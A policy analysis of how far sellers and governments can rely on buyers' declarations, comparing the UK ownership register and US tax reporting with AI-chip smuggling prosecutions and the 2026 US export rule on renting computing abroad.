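In 2016, Britain began requiring companies to declare their real owners, legally termed "people with significant control", who usually hold more than a quarter of the shares or votes. Companies sent the names to Companies House, the government registrar, which published them free of charge but for years had no power to verify them. Knowingly or recklessly filing false information was a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

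The campaign group Global Witness searched the register in 2018 and found about 4,000 owners listed as under two years old, including one who had not yet been born. Many of these were probably typing errors, but the registrar had accepted them all. In the same year, the government announced its first successful prosecution for filing false company information. The defendant, who had registered companies in politicians' names without their knowledge to show that nobody checked, had to pay about £12,000.

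Errors like these are easy to count because the entries are obviously impossible. An entry that gives a nominee's plausible name looks the same as a true one, so nobody knows how much of the register was false. Publication let journalists and banks look for oddities, but they still had no independent list of owners to compare with the declared one.

Companies House (2026) states that identity verification became compulsory for directors and people with significant control on 18 November 2025. Most can verify on a phone, and users of the government's app took an average of 2.4 minutes in a trial period, so the burden is small compared with the investigations that American banks make. Acting as a director without having verified is now unlawful, and the company may be committing an offence too, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Essential Corporate News* (2025).

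People already on the register have until 17 November 2026 at the latest to verify their identity. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that 55 per cent of directors and 42 per cent of people with significant control had given Companies House proof of a verified identity by the end of June. The rest were not necessarily in breach, because existing directors fall due when their company files its annual statement, and many people with significant control fall due in the month of their birthday. If those dates are spread evenly, about three-fifths had passed by the end of June, which would put directors slightly behind schedule and people with significant control much further behind.

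The figures count people who have completed the procedure, so they don't show whether false entries have fallen. Any fall would also be hard to credit to verification alone, because Companies House gained powers in March 2024 to query and reject suspicious filings and to demand a proper office address. The full effect should take longer to appear, because the requirement will apply later to corporate directors, limited partnerships and the officers of companies registered as controlling another company. PKF Francis Clark (2026) reports that people who file documents on a company's behalf will not have to verify before the end of 2027.

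The new procedure establishes that a named owner is a real person who knows about the entry, but not that this person owns the company. That central claim would remain unchecked even if every owner's identity were verified. A nominee with a passport can pass in a few minutes. However, nominees can no longer say that somebody used their name without permission, and a prosecutor would know where to find them.

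After 2026, a British company's register entry will therefore give a chip seller better evidence that the listed owner exists. The seller would still need to check share records, funding or contracts to find out who that owner is acting for.

### Tax returns

Tax offers the clearest comparison, because US taxpayers report every kind of income on one return, signed under penalty of perjury, whether the government can check it easily or hardly at all. A wilfully false return can be punished by up to three years in prison, and civil fraud carries a penalty of 75 per cent of the tax evaded.

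The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has more information about some kinds of income than others. Employers report wages and withhold tax from each payment, and banks report interest. But often nobody else reports what customers pay a self-employed plumber, so the IRS relies on the plumber's own figure unless it audits the plumber.

For the tax years 2014 to 2016, people misreported about 1 per cent of wages and 55 per cent of the income of non-farm sole proprietors, according to the IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022). The second figure is the net amount missing from returns as a share of what should have been reported, not the share of proprietors who cheat, so either a few large evaders or many small ones could produce it. The Congressional Research Service (2023) estimates that tax on income with little or no outside reporting is understated by $126 billion a year.

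Withholding is an obvious rival explanation, since an employee cannot keep tax that the employer has already sent to the government. Older figures in IRS's *Tax Gap Figures* help to separate the two:

| What the IRS receives from others | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|
| Little or no information | 53.9% |
| Some information | 8.6% |
| Substantial information | 4.5% |
| Substantial information, and tax withheld | 1.2% |

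Most of the fall comes with the first outside reports, before any tax is withheld. Withholding then removes much of the little that remains.

The groups also differ in other ways. Business income is harder to calculate than a salary, so honest mistakes account for some of the gap, and people who want to evade tax may choose to work for themselves. The IRS must also estimate the income that its auditors miss, which makes the highest figure the least certain. Accounting for these factors could considerably reduce the difference between 54 per cent and 4.5 per cent, but would not come close to eliminating it. GAO likewise concludes that how accurately people report income is closely related to whether third parties report it too.

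Outside reports work partly because an employer has little reason to help an employee hide wages, which it usually deducts from its own taxable profit. The employee also knows in advance that the IRS will receive the employer's figure. A computer can compare that figure with the employee's, so the IRS is likely to catch a lie about wages and doesn't need to open an investigation to do so.

### What made the declarations work better or worse

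Across these cases, an independent record mattered more than the severity of the penalty. Every line of the tax return carried the same threat of prison, yet misreporting varied more than tenfold between lines. Gun buyers faced ten years in prison, yet 112,090 of them still had to be stopped by a records check. The record also has to be used in time. In 2020 the US government made payments before checking data it already held, which would have exposed many false Social Security numbers.

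Sellers of AI chips have nothing like the employer's wage report to confirm who the final user is. A reseller or data centre could confirm it, but it profits from the sale that a truthful answer might prevent, so its confirmation is less reliable than an employer's.

The ability to recover money later helped tax collection but did little for pandemic aid. The IRS can take unpaid tax from a resident's wages or bank account years later. Identity thieves who claimed pandemic aid had often spent or moved the money before anyone investigated, and the people whose names they had used did not owe it. Among chip buyers abroad, money would likewise be easier to recover from an established firm than from a shell company.

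Punishing a false certification requires an identifiable signer, but having one does not ensure punishment. Gun buyers show identification in person, yet prosecutors charged almost none of those who were denied a purchase, partly because there were so many. Far fewer buyers order advanced chips by the thousand than buy guns or claim benefits, so the authorities could investigate a much larger share of suspicious chip orders if they had the staff and could obtain evidence abroad. A popular hosted model has millions of accounts, so the number of users to police would be closer to that for gun sales.

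Whether a later check is useful depends on timing. After a false tax return, the government can usually still claim the money it is owed, with interest, following an audit two years later. In the unemployment programme, automatic backdating meant that large sums could be paid before a check took place. When one applicant failed to complete an identity check about a month after applying, the state had already paid over $9,000.

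| Access | Independent record of the buyer's claims | What the seller can take back | Signer | Time before harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Partial for ownership, very little for the final user | Support and future orders | A company officer, possibly a nominee | Weeks or months after installation |
| Rented computing | The same, plus the provider's own usage data | Future access | The account holder, possibly a reseller | Days to months |
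| Hosted model | Sometimes good for profession or employer | Future access | Uncertain unless the provider verifies identity | Possibly minutes |
| Downloaded weights | Sometimes good for profession or employer | Nothing in practice | Uncertain unless the developer verifies identity | Any time after the download |

Rented computing comes closest to the conditions under which self-reporting works for tax, because the provider can check what the customer reports against its own usage data. Chips and downloaded weights are closer to the pandemic payments of 2020.

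## What the chip-diversion cases show

By mid-November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarised in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan have also brought cases. The charges describe how buyers of restricted AI chips got past sellers' paperwork, and sometimes inspections. Some defendants have pleaded guilty. The others are presumed innocent, and most of what is known about their conduct comes from the prosecution.

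### Super Micro and the dummy servers

The largest case concerns servers made by the Californian manufacturer Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice-president of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1" in the indictment) to order servers containing Nvidia chips. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

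Company-1 claimed to be the final user. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false documents and messages to support that claim, because the manufacturer's compliance team had to approve the orders.

Besides collecting a signature, the team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which goes through the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. BIS's guidance tells sellers to ask whether a customer's site can run the servers, but a seller given these leases in reply would have had to contact the landlord to find out that they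 were false.

In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers in an audit, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. Some of the same replicas were in a rented warehouse in December, when the Commerce Department came to inspect. The day before that visit, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. EconoTimes also reports that Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm while answering questions.

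The camera footage and the defendants' encrypted messages are now part of the evidence. The Justice Department has not said what first made investigators suspicious, but the holds suggest the size of the orders had worried the manufacturer's staff much earlier.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. News reports date the plea to October 2026, although EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large.

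Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant. Supermicro told AP that the alleged conduct broke its policies and compliance controls, and its chief executive later said that the individuals had deceived the company too. If the charges are true, part of the seller's management was helping the buyer to mislead the rest. When a buyer makes a declaration, the seller normally wants to know whether it is true. Here a senior executive and a regional manager allegedly shared the buyer's interest in getting the order approved, and they knew what the compliance team would ask.

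### Front companies in Houston and Tampa

The defendants in the Houston investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, allegedly used simpler methods. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips over about eight months.

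Hao Global bought from a supplier in North Carolina. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that Hao Global posed as a lawful reseller with customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand, when its real customers were in China. Hsu also shipped the chips abroad after acknowledging in writing that they could not leave the United States without an export license, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

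In November 2024 Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect his first order. Anyone who visited his company in return would have found a vacant office suite with a fake address. The company was genuine, and because Hsu had founded it in 2014, it was old enough to pass the first check in BIS's guidance, on the date of incorporation. It would have failed a check of its trading history, because it had been inactive until October 2024 and then suddenly began buying millions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

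The US Attorney described Hao Global as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). More than $50 million in transfers linked to China paid for the chips. The supplier may have seen only a payment from a Texas company, but it could have asked where a dormant business got the money.

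The shipping papers described the first batch as "Computer Servers". In February 2025, Commerce Department agents in Atlanta stopped a shipment of 32 chips whose papers misclassified the goods. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China in all. Hsu's written acknowledgement did not stop any of them, but it is the kind of document that Kutz told Congress was useful in court for showing what a buyer knew.

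Prosecutors charged two more men in connection with Gatekeeper. Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, allegedly worked with people who obtained chips through straw purchasers, who buy on someone else's behalf. The purchasers allegedly told sellers that the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. At a New Jersey warehouse, workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a non-existent brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched them on 12 May 2025, and agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day.

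The other man, Benlin Yuan, headed the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing company. The Department of Justice alleges that he agreed to tell the people inspecting the relabelled chips not to reveal that the chips were bound for China. After the authorities detained some of the equipment, he allegedly discussed what false story about the customer might get it released. That story would be a second false declaration, to officials who already had reason to doubt the first. Both men were in custody when prosecutors announced the charges in December 2025.

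In the Tampa case, the front company was Janford Realtor. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) says the company never took part in a property deal. Two defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned Janford. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment alleges that they and a third defendant, Jing Chen, found customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and another American company. The defendants allegedly lied about where the chips were going.

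Janford's line of business should have stopped the order. In FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, the US Attorney asks why a Tampa realty company was sending such chips to Malaysia and Thailand, and sellers are expected to ask much the same question under BIS's guidance. But prosecutors allege that the supplier, Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, was part of the conspiracy. If so, Janford's statements did not deceive him, and the check had to come from a company further up the supply chain or from the government.

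The indictment describes four exports. The first two took 400 older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the third and fourth, which involved ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips. Prosecutors did not explain in their November 2025 announcement how agents found out about them. The announcement reports charges against all four defendants but no finding of guilt.

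### Los Angeles, Singapore and Keelung

On 1 October 2026 prosecutors in Los Angeles announced charges against Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that he and others allegedly sent servers worth over $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024, some to the Chinese government. They are accused of naming final users and destinations in Malaysia and Singapore that did not require a licence.

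Here the exporter made the alleged false declaration, and the American export system relied on it. According to EconoTimes, the paperwork appeared valid when the chips left the United States. An official who read only the papers would have had no reason to stop the shipments. Exports of advanced chips to both countries have generally needed a licence since November 2026, so an official would now see such claims before shipment. The charges against Lui came about two years after the last alleged exports.

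The Singapore prosecutions deal with buyer declarations most directly. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation. They accused two of them of giving server suppliers an undertaking that the machines would go only to the authorised final users, and the third of falsely representing that a particular company would be the final user.

Fraud law lets Singapore act without enforcing American rules. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use it to get around them. He also said that most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips. A Singapore address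 on an order may therefore be only the billing address.

In Taiwan, the Keelung District Prosecutors Office indicted nine people on 24 August 2026. It alleges that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. Public reports describe how the servers moved in more detail than what the buyers stated, but the alleged partial diversion suggests that inspectors should choose which servers to check at random. If the other 56 servers were still at the declared address, an operator that chose which racks to show could give a convincing tour. An inspector who picked three serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's list of all 130 would have about a 92 per cent chance of asking for at least one missing server. Random selection would lose this advantage if the operator could move the stickers to dummies, as Sun allegedly did.

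### Megaspeed: a disputed case

No prosecutor has charged Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the company began as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese games company, and that the US government has been investigating who owns it and whether it smuggled chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

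These are separate questions, and a false answer to each would break a different promise. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were Chinese, Megaspeed would have needed a licence to buy restricted chips, even if every server were in Malaysia. If its ownership was as declared but it had sent servers to Shanghai, it would have lied about the final user or location. Megaspeed could also have rented the servers to Chinese companies over the internet, which the export rules did little to prevent until November 2026. Evidence that a Chinese company used a Megaspeed server would not by itself show that Megaspeed had made a false declaration, unless it had promised its supplier not to allow such use.

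Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after monitoring for suspicious chip sales. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began their own inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in server purchases. In May, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Indirect sales matter because Nvidia's chips typically reach a data centre inside computers built by another company, so the buyer may give its declaration to a server maker or distributor instead of Nvidia.

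In June 2025 BIS agents and Singapore police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The two US departments have not published the findings. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. The joint statement gives no reason, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), later told senators it was because servers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before installation and "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then decided to stop sales.

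The refusal gave Nvidia information that a signed form could not have provided. An honest company may have reasons to restrict visitors, such as protecting its customers' secrets, but it can usually arrange for someone to count the servers. Nvidia acted on the refusal without having to prove where the servers were, but it could not recover the chips Megaspeed already had.

The ban may not have stopped Megaspeed from buying chips. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to work on export controls in the White House, says the company kept buying them afterwards. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, reports that he also asked whether the ban covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries. The joint statement does not address either point. If he is right,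 a seller's ban needs to name the buyer's affiliates, and distributors need to know about the ban.

HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞* reports that Singapore's police did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had made false representations in buying servers. They did find that she had deliberately given false information to play down her role in Megaspeed, and issued her a stern warning. According to the government, she had been chief executive, chair and one of the company's main controllers. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. The police are still investigating the company and six other people. Malaysia is investigating Megaspeed's local unit, but the country's trade minister said in November that his government had received no evidence of data-centre tenants re-exporting chips in breach of US rules.

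The United States did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's decision. BIS listed six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, a lower standard than proof that they had diverted anything. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes Senator Pete Ricketts asking why it took so long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that four agencies had wanted the listing for months but the decision belonged to Commerce. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

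McGuire thinks the listing will have little effect. Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports his objection that BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule, which can extend US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. He argues that without this rule, Megaspeed could still obtain foreign-made chips unless other controls covered them. The November rule separately covers advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so the gap may be narrower than he suggests.

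Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said that Nvidia had neither knowingly diverted its technology nor broken export controls. He said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He also said that Nvidia had not found proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating. In his opening statement, he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Nvidia has begun requiring customers to use software that tracks chips.

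Senators of both parties thought Jensen Huang should have known more. He said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, but some were reportedly turning up in Shanghai, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". John Kennedy, another Republican, pressed Huang on red flags, because Huang had not told Nvidia's board or the government about his personal relationship with Alice Huang, which was a conflict of interest.

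It is also still unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for checking customers. Lawmakers said Jensen Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a company making video-game chips. An unnamed source told KIOS that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia subpoenas but did not regard it as a target.

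Huang describes the supply-chain problem fairly, but his point is a weak defence of relying on declarations. A chip designer three sales away from the final user learns little from its own customer's signature, so it needs evidence from where the servers are. Nvidia had apparently recognised this, because it tried to inspect the boxes. Bessent's criticism that Nvidia was selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies" goes further than his own government has proved. More than two years after Commerce began investigating, no authority has publicly established where all of Megaspeed's chips are. If two governments with search powers have struggled to confirm or disprove a declaration about location, a seller's compliance team is unlikely to do better without visiting the site.

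### Which failures an identity check would have missed

Most of these orders would have passed identity verification, because the prosecuted schemes mostly relied on real people and companies, whereas the undercover GAO buyers had invented theirs.

| Failure | Where prosecutors describe it | Would verifying the buyer's identity have exposed it? | What might have |
|---|---|---|---|
| False final user | Hao Global (admitted), Gong, Lui, one of the Singapore charges | No, because the lie was about another party | Contacting the named user independently |
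| True buyer with a hidden customer | Company-1, Janford | No, because the buyer existed under its own name | Questions about its business and source of funds |
| Later resale | Possibly Keelung, where the timing of the decision is unclear | No, because the resale had not happened | Repeated inspections |
| Insider help | Super Micro, Janford's supplier | No | Compliance staff whom sales managers cannot overrule |
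| Staged inspection | Super Micro | No, though checking Sun's identity would have helped | Switching the servers on |

Checking the address might have exposed Hao Global, since its office was vacant and the address was fake. An identity check that stopped at the company register and Hsu's passport would have found a ten-year-old Texas company and its real owner. Eligibility verification might not have helped either, because Hsu was an American citizen and a Chinese customer can supply the money without owning any shares.

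Insider help and staged inspections get past checks made after the declaration. They also explain why a second document may add little. Company-1 allegedly had a purchase order, supporting correspondence and leases, which all agreed because the same people had arranged them. The leases could have counted as independent evidence only if they had come from the landlord.

Sun allegedly posed as a law-firm assistant, and a call to the firm might have revealed this. It is the clearest case where verifying identity would have worked, but the person to verify was not the buyer.

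In the US cases, prosecutors allege that there was a plan from the start to divert the goods, perhaps because such plans leave messages and payments that prove intent. None of the cases clearly concerns a buyer who signed honestly and later changed its mind. A company that bought servers for its own use, ran short of money and sold them a year later would be harder to prosecute, and its declaration, honest when signed, would have given no warning of the sale.

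### Smuggling estimates and inspection capacity

Estimates of the total smuggled vary widely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted Nvidia chips entered China in 2024, according to Quartz. In a late 2023 analysis, CNAS had suggested that the volume was relatively low but predicted larger operations, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power. Epoch AI thinks the prediction came true, citing 2024 newspaper investigations that found widespread smuggling.

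The prosecutions can be put on roughly the same scale. CyberScoop's account of the Hao Global case mentions more than 7,000 chips, including those that never left the country. For the cases reported in dollars, an assumed price of $300,000 for a server with eight chips gives the following:

| Case | Alleged value | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, three weeks in 2025 | $510 million | 13,600 |
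| Super Micro, all sales to Company-1 | $2.5 billion | 67,000 |
| Lui, 2023 to 2024 | $300 million | 8,000 |

The second row is an upper limit, because prosecutors have not alleged that every server sold to Company-1 went to China. The cases also cover different years from the CNAS estimate. Even so, a few prosecutions involve more chips than the bottom of the CNAS range for 2024, so that figure seems low for later years. If the true total was near the top of the range, the prosecuted cases could still be a small part of it. These figures are too uncertain to estimate the chance of detection used in the deterrence condition.

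BIS does not have enough staff to settle the matter by inspection. Its 1,840 end-use checks in the 2025 fiscal year covered all kinds of controlled goods. Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, describes "chronic underresourcing" at the agency and notes that one shipment of high-end chips cost more than the agency's annual enforcement budget.

But the number of declared sites may be manageable. Malaysia's trade minister said the country had 117 approved data-centre projects. Visiting each once a year would use about 6 per cent of BIS's 2025 total, though Malaysia would have to agree and the inspectors would have to know what to look for. Singapore says it tracks how chips are deployed in its own data centres and can help US officials check. Such visits would be less useful against a scheme like the one alleged at Super Micro, where the servers were supposedly in storage at a rented warehouse.

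The timing of inspections matters at least as much as their number. The August 2025 audit of Company-1 took place about three months after the alleged $510 million diversion, and the Commerce Department's visit in December came about seven months after it. A perfect inspection in December would have found the servers missing, which could have stopped further sales and supported a prosecution, but the servers would already have been in China.

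### Lies that never become a case

These cases cannot show how often buyers' declarations are false, because they include neither honest buyers nor dishonest ones who were never caught. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 orders. In the first, five declarations are false and prosecutors discover all five. In the second, 100 are false and prosecutors discover only five. Both countries would report five cases, although buyers lied twenty times as often in the second.

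The cases also leave out buyers whom the declaration deterred, because an abandoned order creates no record. They under-represent successful checks too, because sellers have little reason to publicise the suspicious orders they refuse. Neither the Super Micro case, which critics cite as proof that declarations do not work, nor the thousands of sales without a prosecution that sellers point to, is enough to show whether declarations prevent diversion.

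Prosecutors are also more likely to catch some kinds of liar than others. Hsu, Lui, Liaw and the Janford defendants all lived in the United States, where agents could arrest them and obtain their records. A front company in Southeast Asia that deals only with a local distributor leaves much less evidence within an American prosecutor's reach. The prominence of American defendants therefore does not show that most diversion starts in America. Large schemes may also be overrepresented because they attract attention, as Company-1's purchases did.

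Researchers can partly avoid this problem by starting in China and working backwards. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three ways in which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutions. This method can find chips that no prosecutor has noticed. It is less useful for studying declarations, because a chip in a Chinese laboratory may have arrived through a false end-user statement, a later resale or a seller who never asked for a statement.

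BIS would learn more from a random sample of completed sales. Each year it could test the servers at 100 declared installations against the manufacturer's records and publish both the passes and the failures. If it found no false declarations of location, it could be roughly 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 3 per cent, provided that the inspectors could recognise dummy servers.

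## What export rules now accept on the buyer's word

Most of the schemes that prosecutors describe relied on a seller believing a statement about the final user. On 19 November 2026 BIS changed how much of such a statement a seller of AI chips may take on trust. Its rule on remote access is an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once while BIS collects comments, here until 19 January 2027. BIS said it issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue it.

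According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a Chinese company that cannot lawfully buy restricted chips has been able to obtain computing power by renting such chips in someone else's data centre, smuggling them through a third country, or designing its own and paying a foreign factory to make them. The November rule tightens controls on all three routes.

### Renting chips abroad

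For several years, renting computing capacity appeared to be lawful, because BIS had advised that supplying it was not an export. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips. According to National Law Review, much of this demand came from data centres that served customers in China, though smugglers probably took some of the chips into China too.

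Journalists have documented several rentals. In August 2024 Reuters reported on tender documents in which at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University paid a Chinese intermediary about $28,000 for an Amazon cloud account with access to A100 and H100 chips. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use. Neither arrangement required a false declaration, because BIS did not then treat renting as an export.

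In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese company had trained AI models on about 300 rented servers in Malaysia, using data that its engineers had carried there on hard drives. It rented the servers through a newly registered Malaysian company with three local directors, which the parties thought would attract less scrutiny. The rental appeared lawful. Anyone who told the servers' supplier that no Chinese company would use them would have made a false declaration, but the newspaper did not establish that anyone had done so.

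BIS now says some rentals of this kind involved unlicensed exports. A 2023 control requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. Holland & Knight report that, in the November rule, BIS says this phrase has always covered exports on a Chinese company's behalf, including exports to a data centre where the company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to disclose the violation.

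National Law Review objects that this makes the prohibition retroactive, and BIS's documents give the objection some support. BIS's earlier text of the control gives the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located abroad, which would be acquiring the chips, not renting them. Guidance from BIS (2026), dated 31 May, likewise describes a licence requirement for exports "to" such companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) concludes from that guidance that genuine data-centre operators whose activities complied with the rules did not have to stop using their chips.

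The dispute over how to read the regulation matters when a buyer promises only to obey the law. Suppose a Malaysian operator told its supplier in 2025 that it complied with US export rules, while a company in Beijing rented most of the operator's chips. That statement could have been false on BIS's present reading, but it was true on the reading that many companies then shared, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the operator knew it was false. A better statement to ask for would have been "No company headquartered in China uses more than half of our computing power," because its truth does not depend on how BIS reads the regulation.

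### The 12 million threshold

The new control is section 744.24 of the export regulations. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to or for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a Country Group D:5 country or Macau.

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. Dividing the threshold by that figure gives the number of chips:

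12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it provides Chinese companies with 758 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would be enough. Because the threshold is set in computing power, the number of chips a data centre can rent out without a licence falls as chips become more powerful.

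If the Malaysian company's fifty servers each held eight H100s, their total TPP would be about 6.3 million. Renting all of them to a company in Beijing would not reach the threshold, though BIS's reading of the 2023 control would cover the rental because the Beijing company would be the only remote user. With B300s in the same fifty servers, the total would be 21.6 million, above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would have totaled about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold.

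WilmerHale's account suggests that BIS adds up the access of all the Chinese companies at a site, so eight customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit. BIS also counts "linked data centres" as one site. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole, even if they are connected only digitally. An operator therefore cannot avoid the control by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between linked buildings on either side of a border.

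A customer might still avoid the limit by using unconnected suppliers. If a company in Hangzhou rented 700 H100s from each of three rival operators, it would have 2,100 chips, but each operator could truthfully declare that it was below the limit, and only the customer would know the total. Training one large model would be harder on chips spread out like this, but the company could run finished models or train several smaller ones.

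The control also covers computing that reaches a Chinese company through somebody else. If a Singaporean start-up with no Chinese shareholders rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model for a client in Shanghai, an exporter that knows about the arrangement needs a licence, even though the client has no account with the data centre. According to Holland & Knight, the same applies if the data centre's customer only helps to train such a model, or supplies models to a Chinese company.

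An ownership search would not reveal the start-up's client, because company registers do not list training contracts. The data centre could examine the start-up's contracts and funding, but in most cases it will probably have to ask the start-up who the model is for. BIS has extended the control to cover who a model is for, which is hard to learn except from the customer's declaration.

### The data centre's records on its customers

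Under a note to section 744.24, the exporter must obtain the checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau, and the exporter must be able to give the information to BIS.

The reference to control matters because a company can lose its Chinese shareholders on paper while the same people still run it. National Law Review quotes BIS as wanting to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Megaspeed, itself a spin-off, would clearly need an examination of who controls it.

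If the data centre will not or cannot supply the information, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS's older advice treated a refusal to sign an end-user statement as a possible warning sign, which left the exporter to decide how much it mattered. Under the new rule, an exporter that ships anyway has to explain why it did not have the knowledge that would make the shipment unlawful. The presumption could also apply when the data centre is honest, for example if its country's privacy law prevents it from naming customers.

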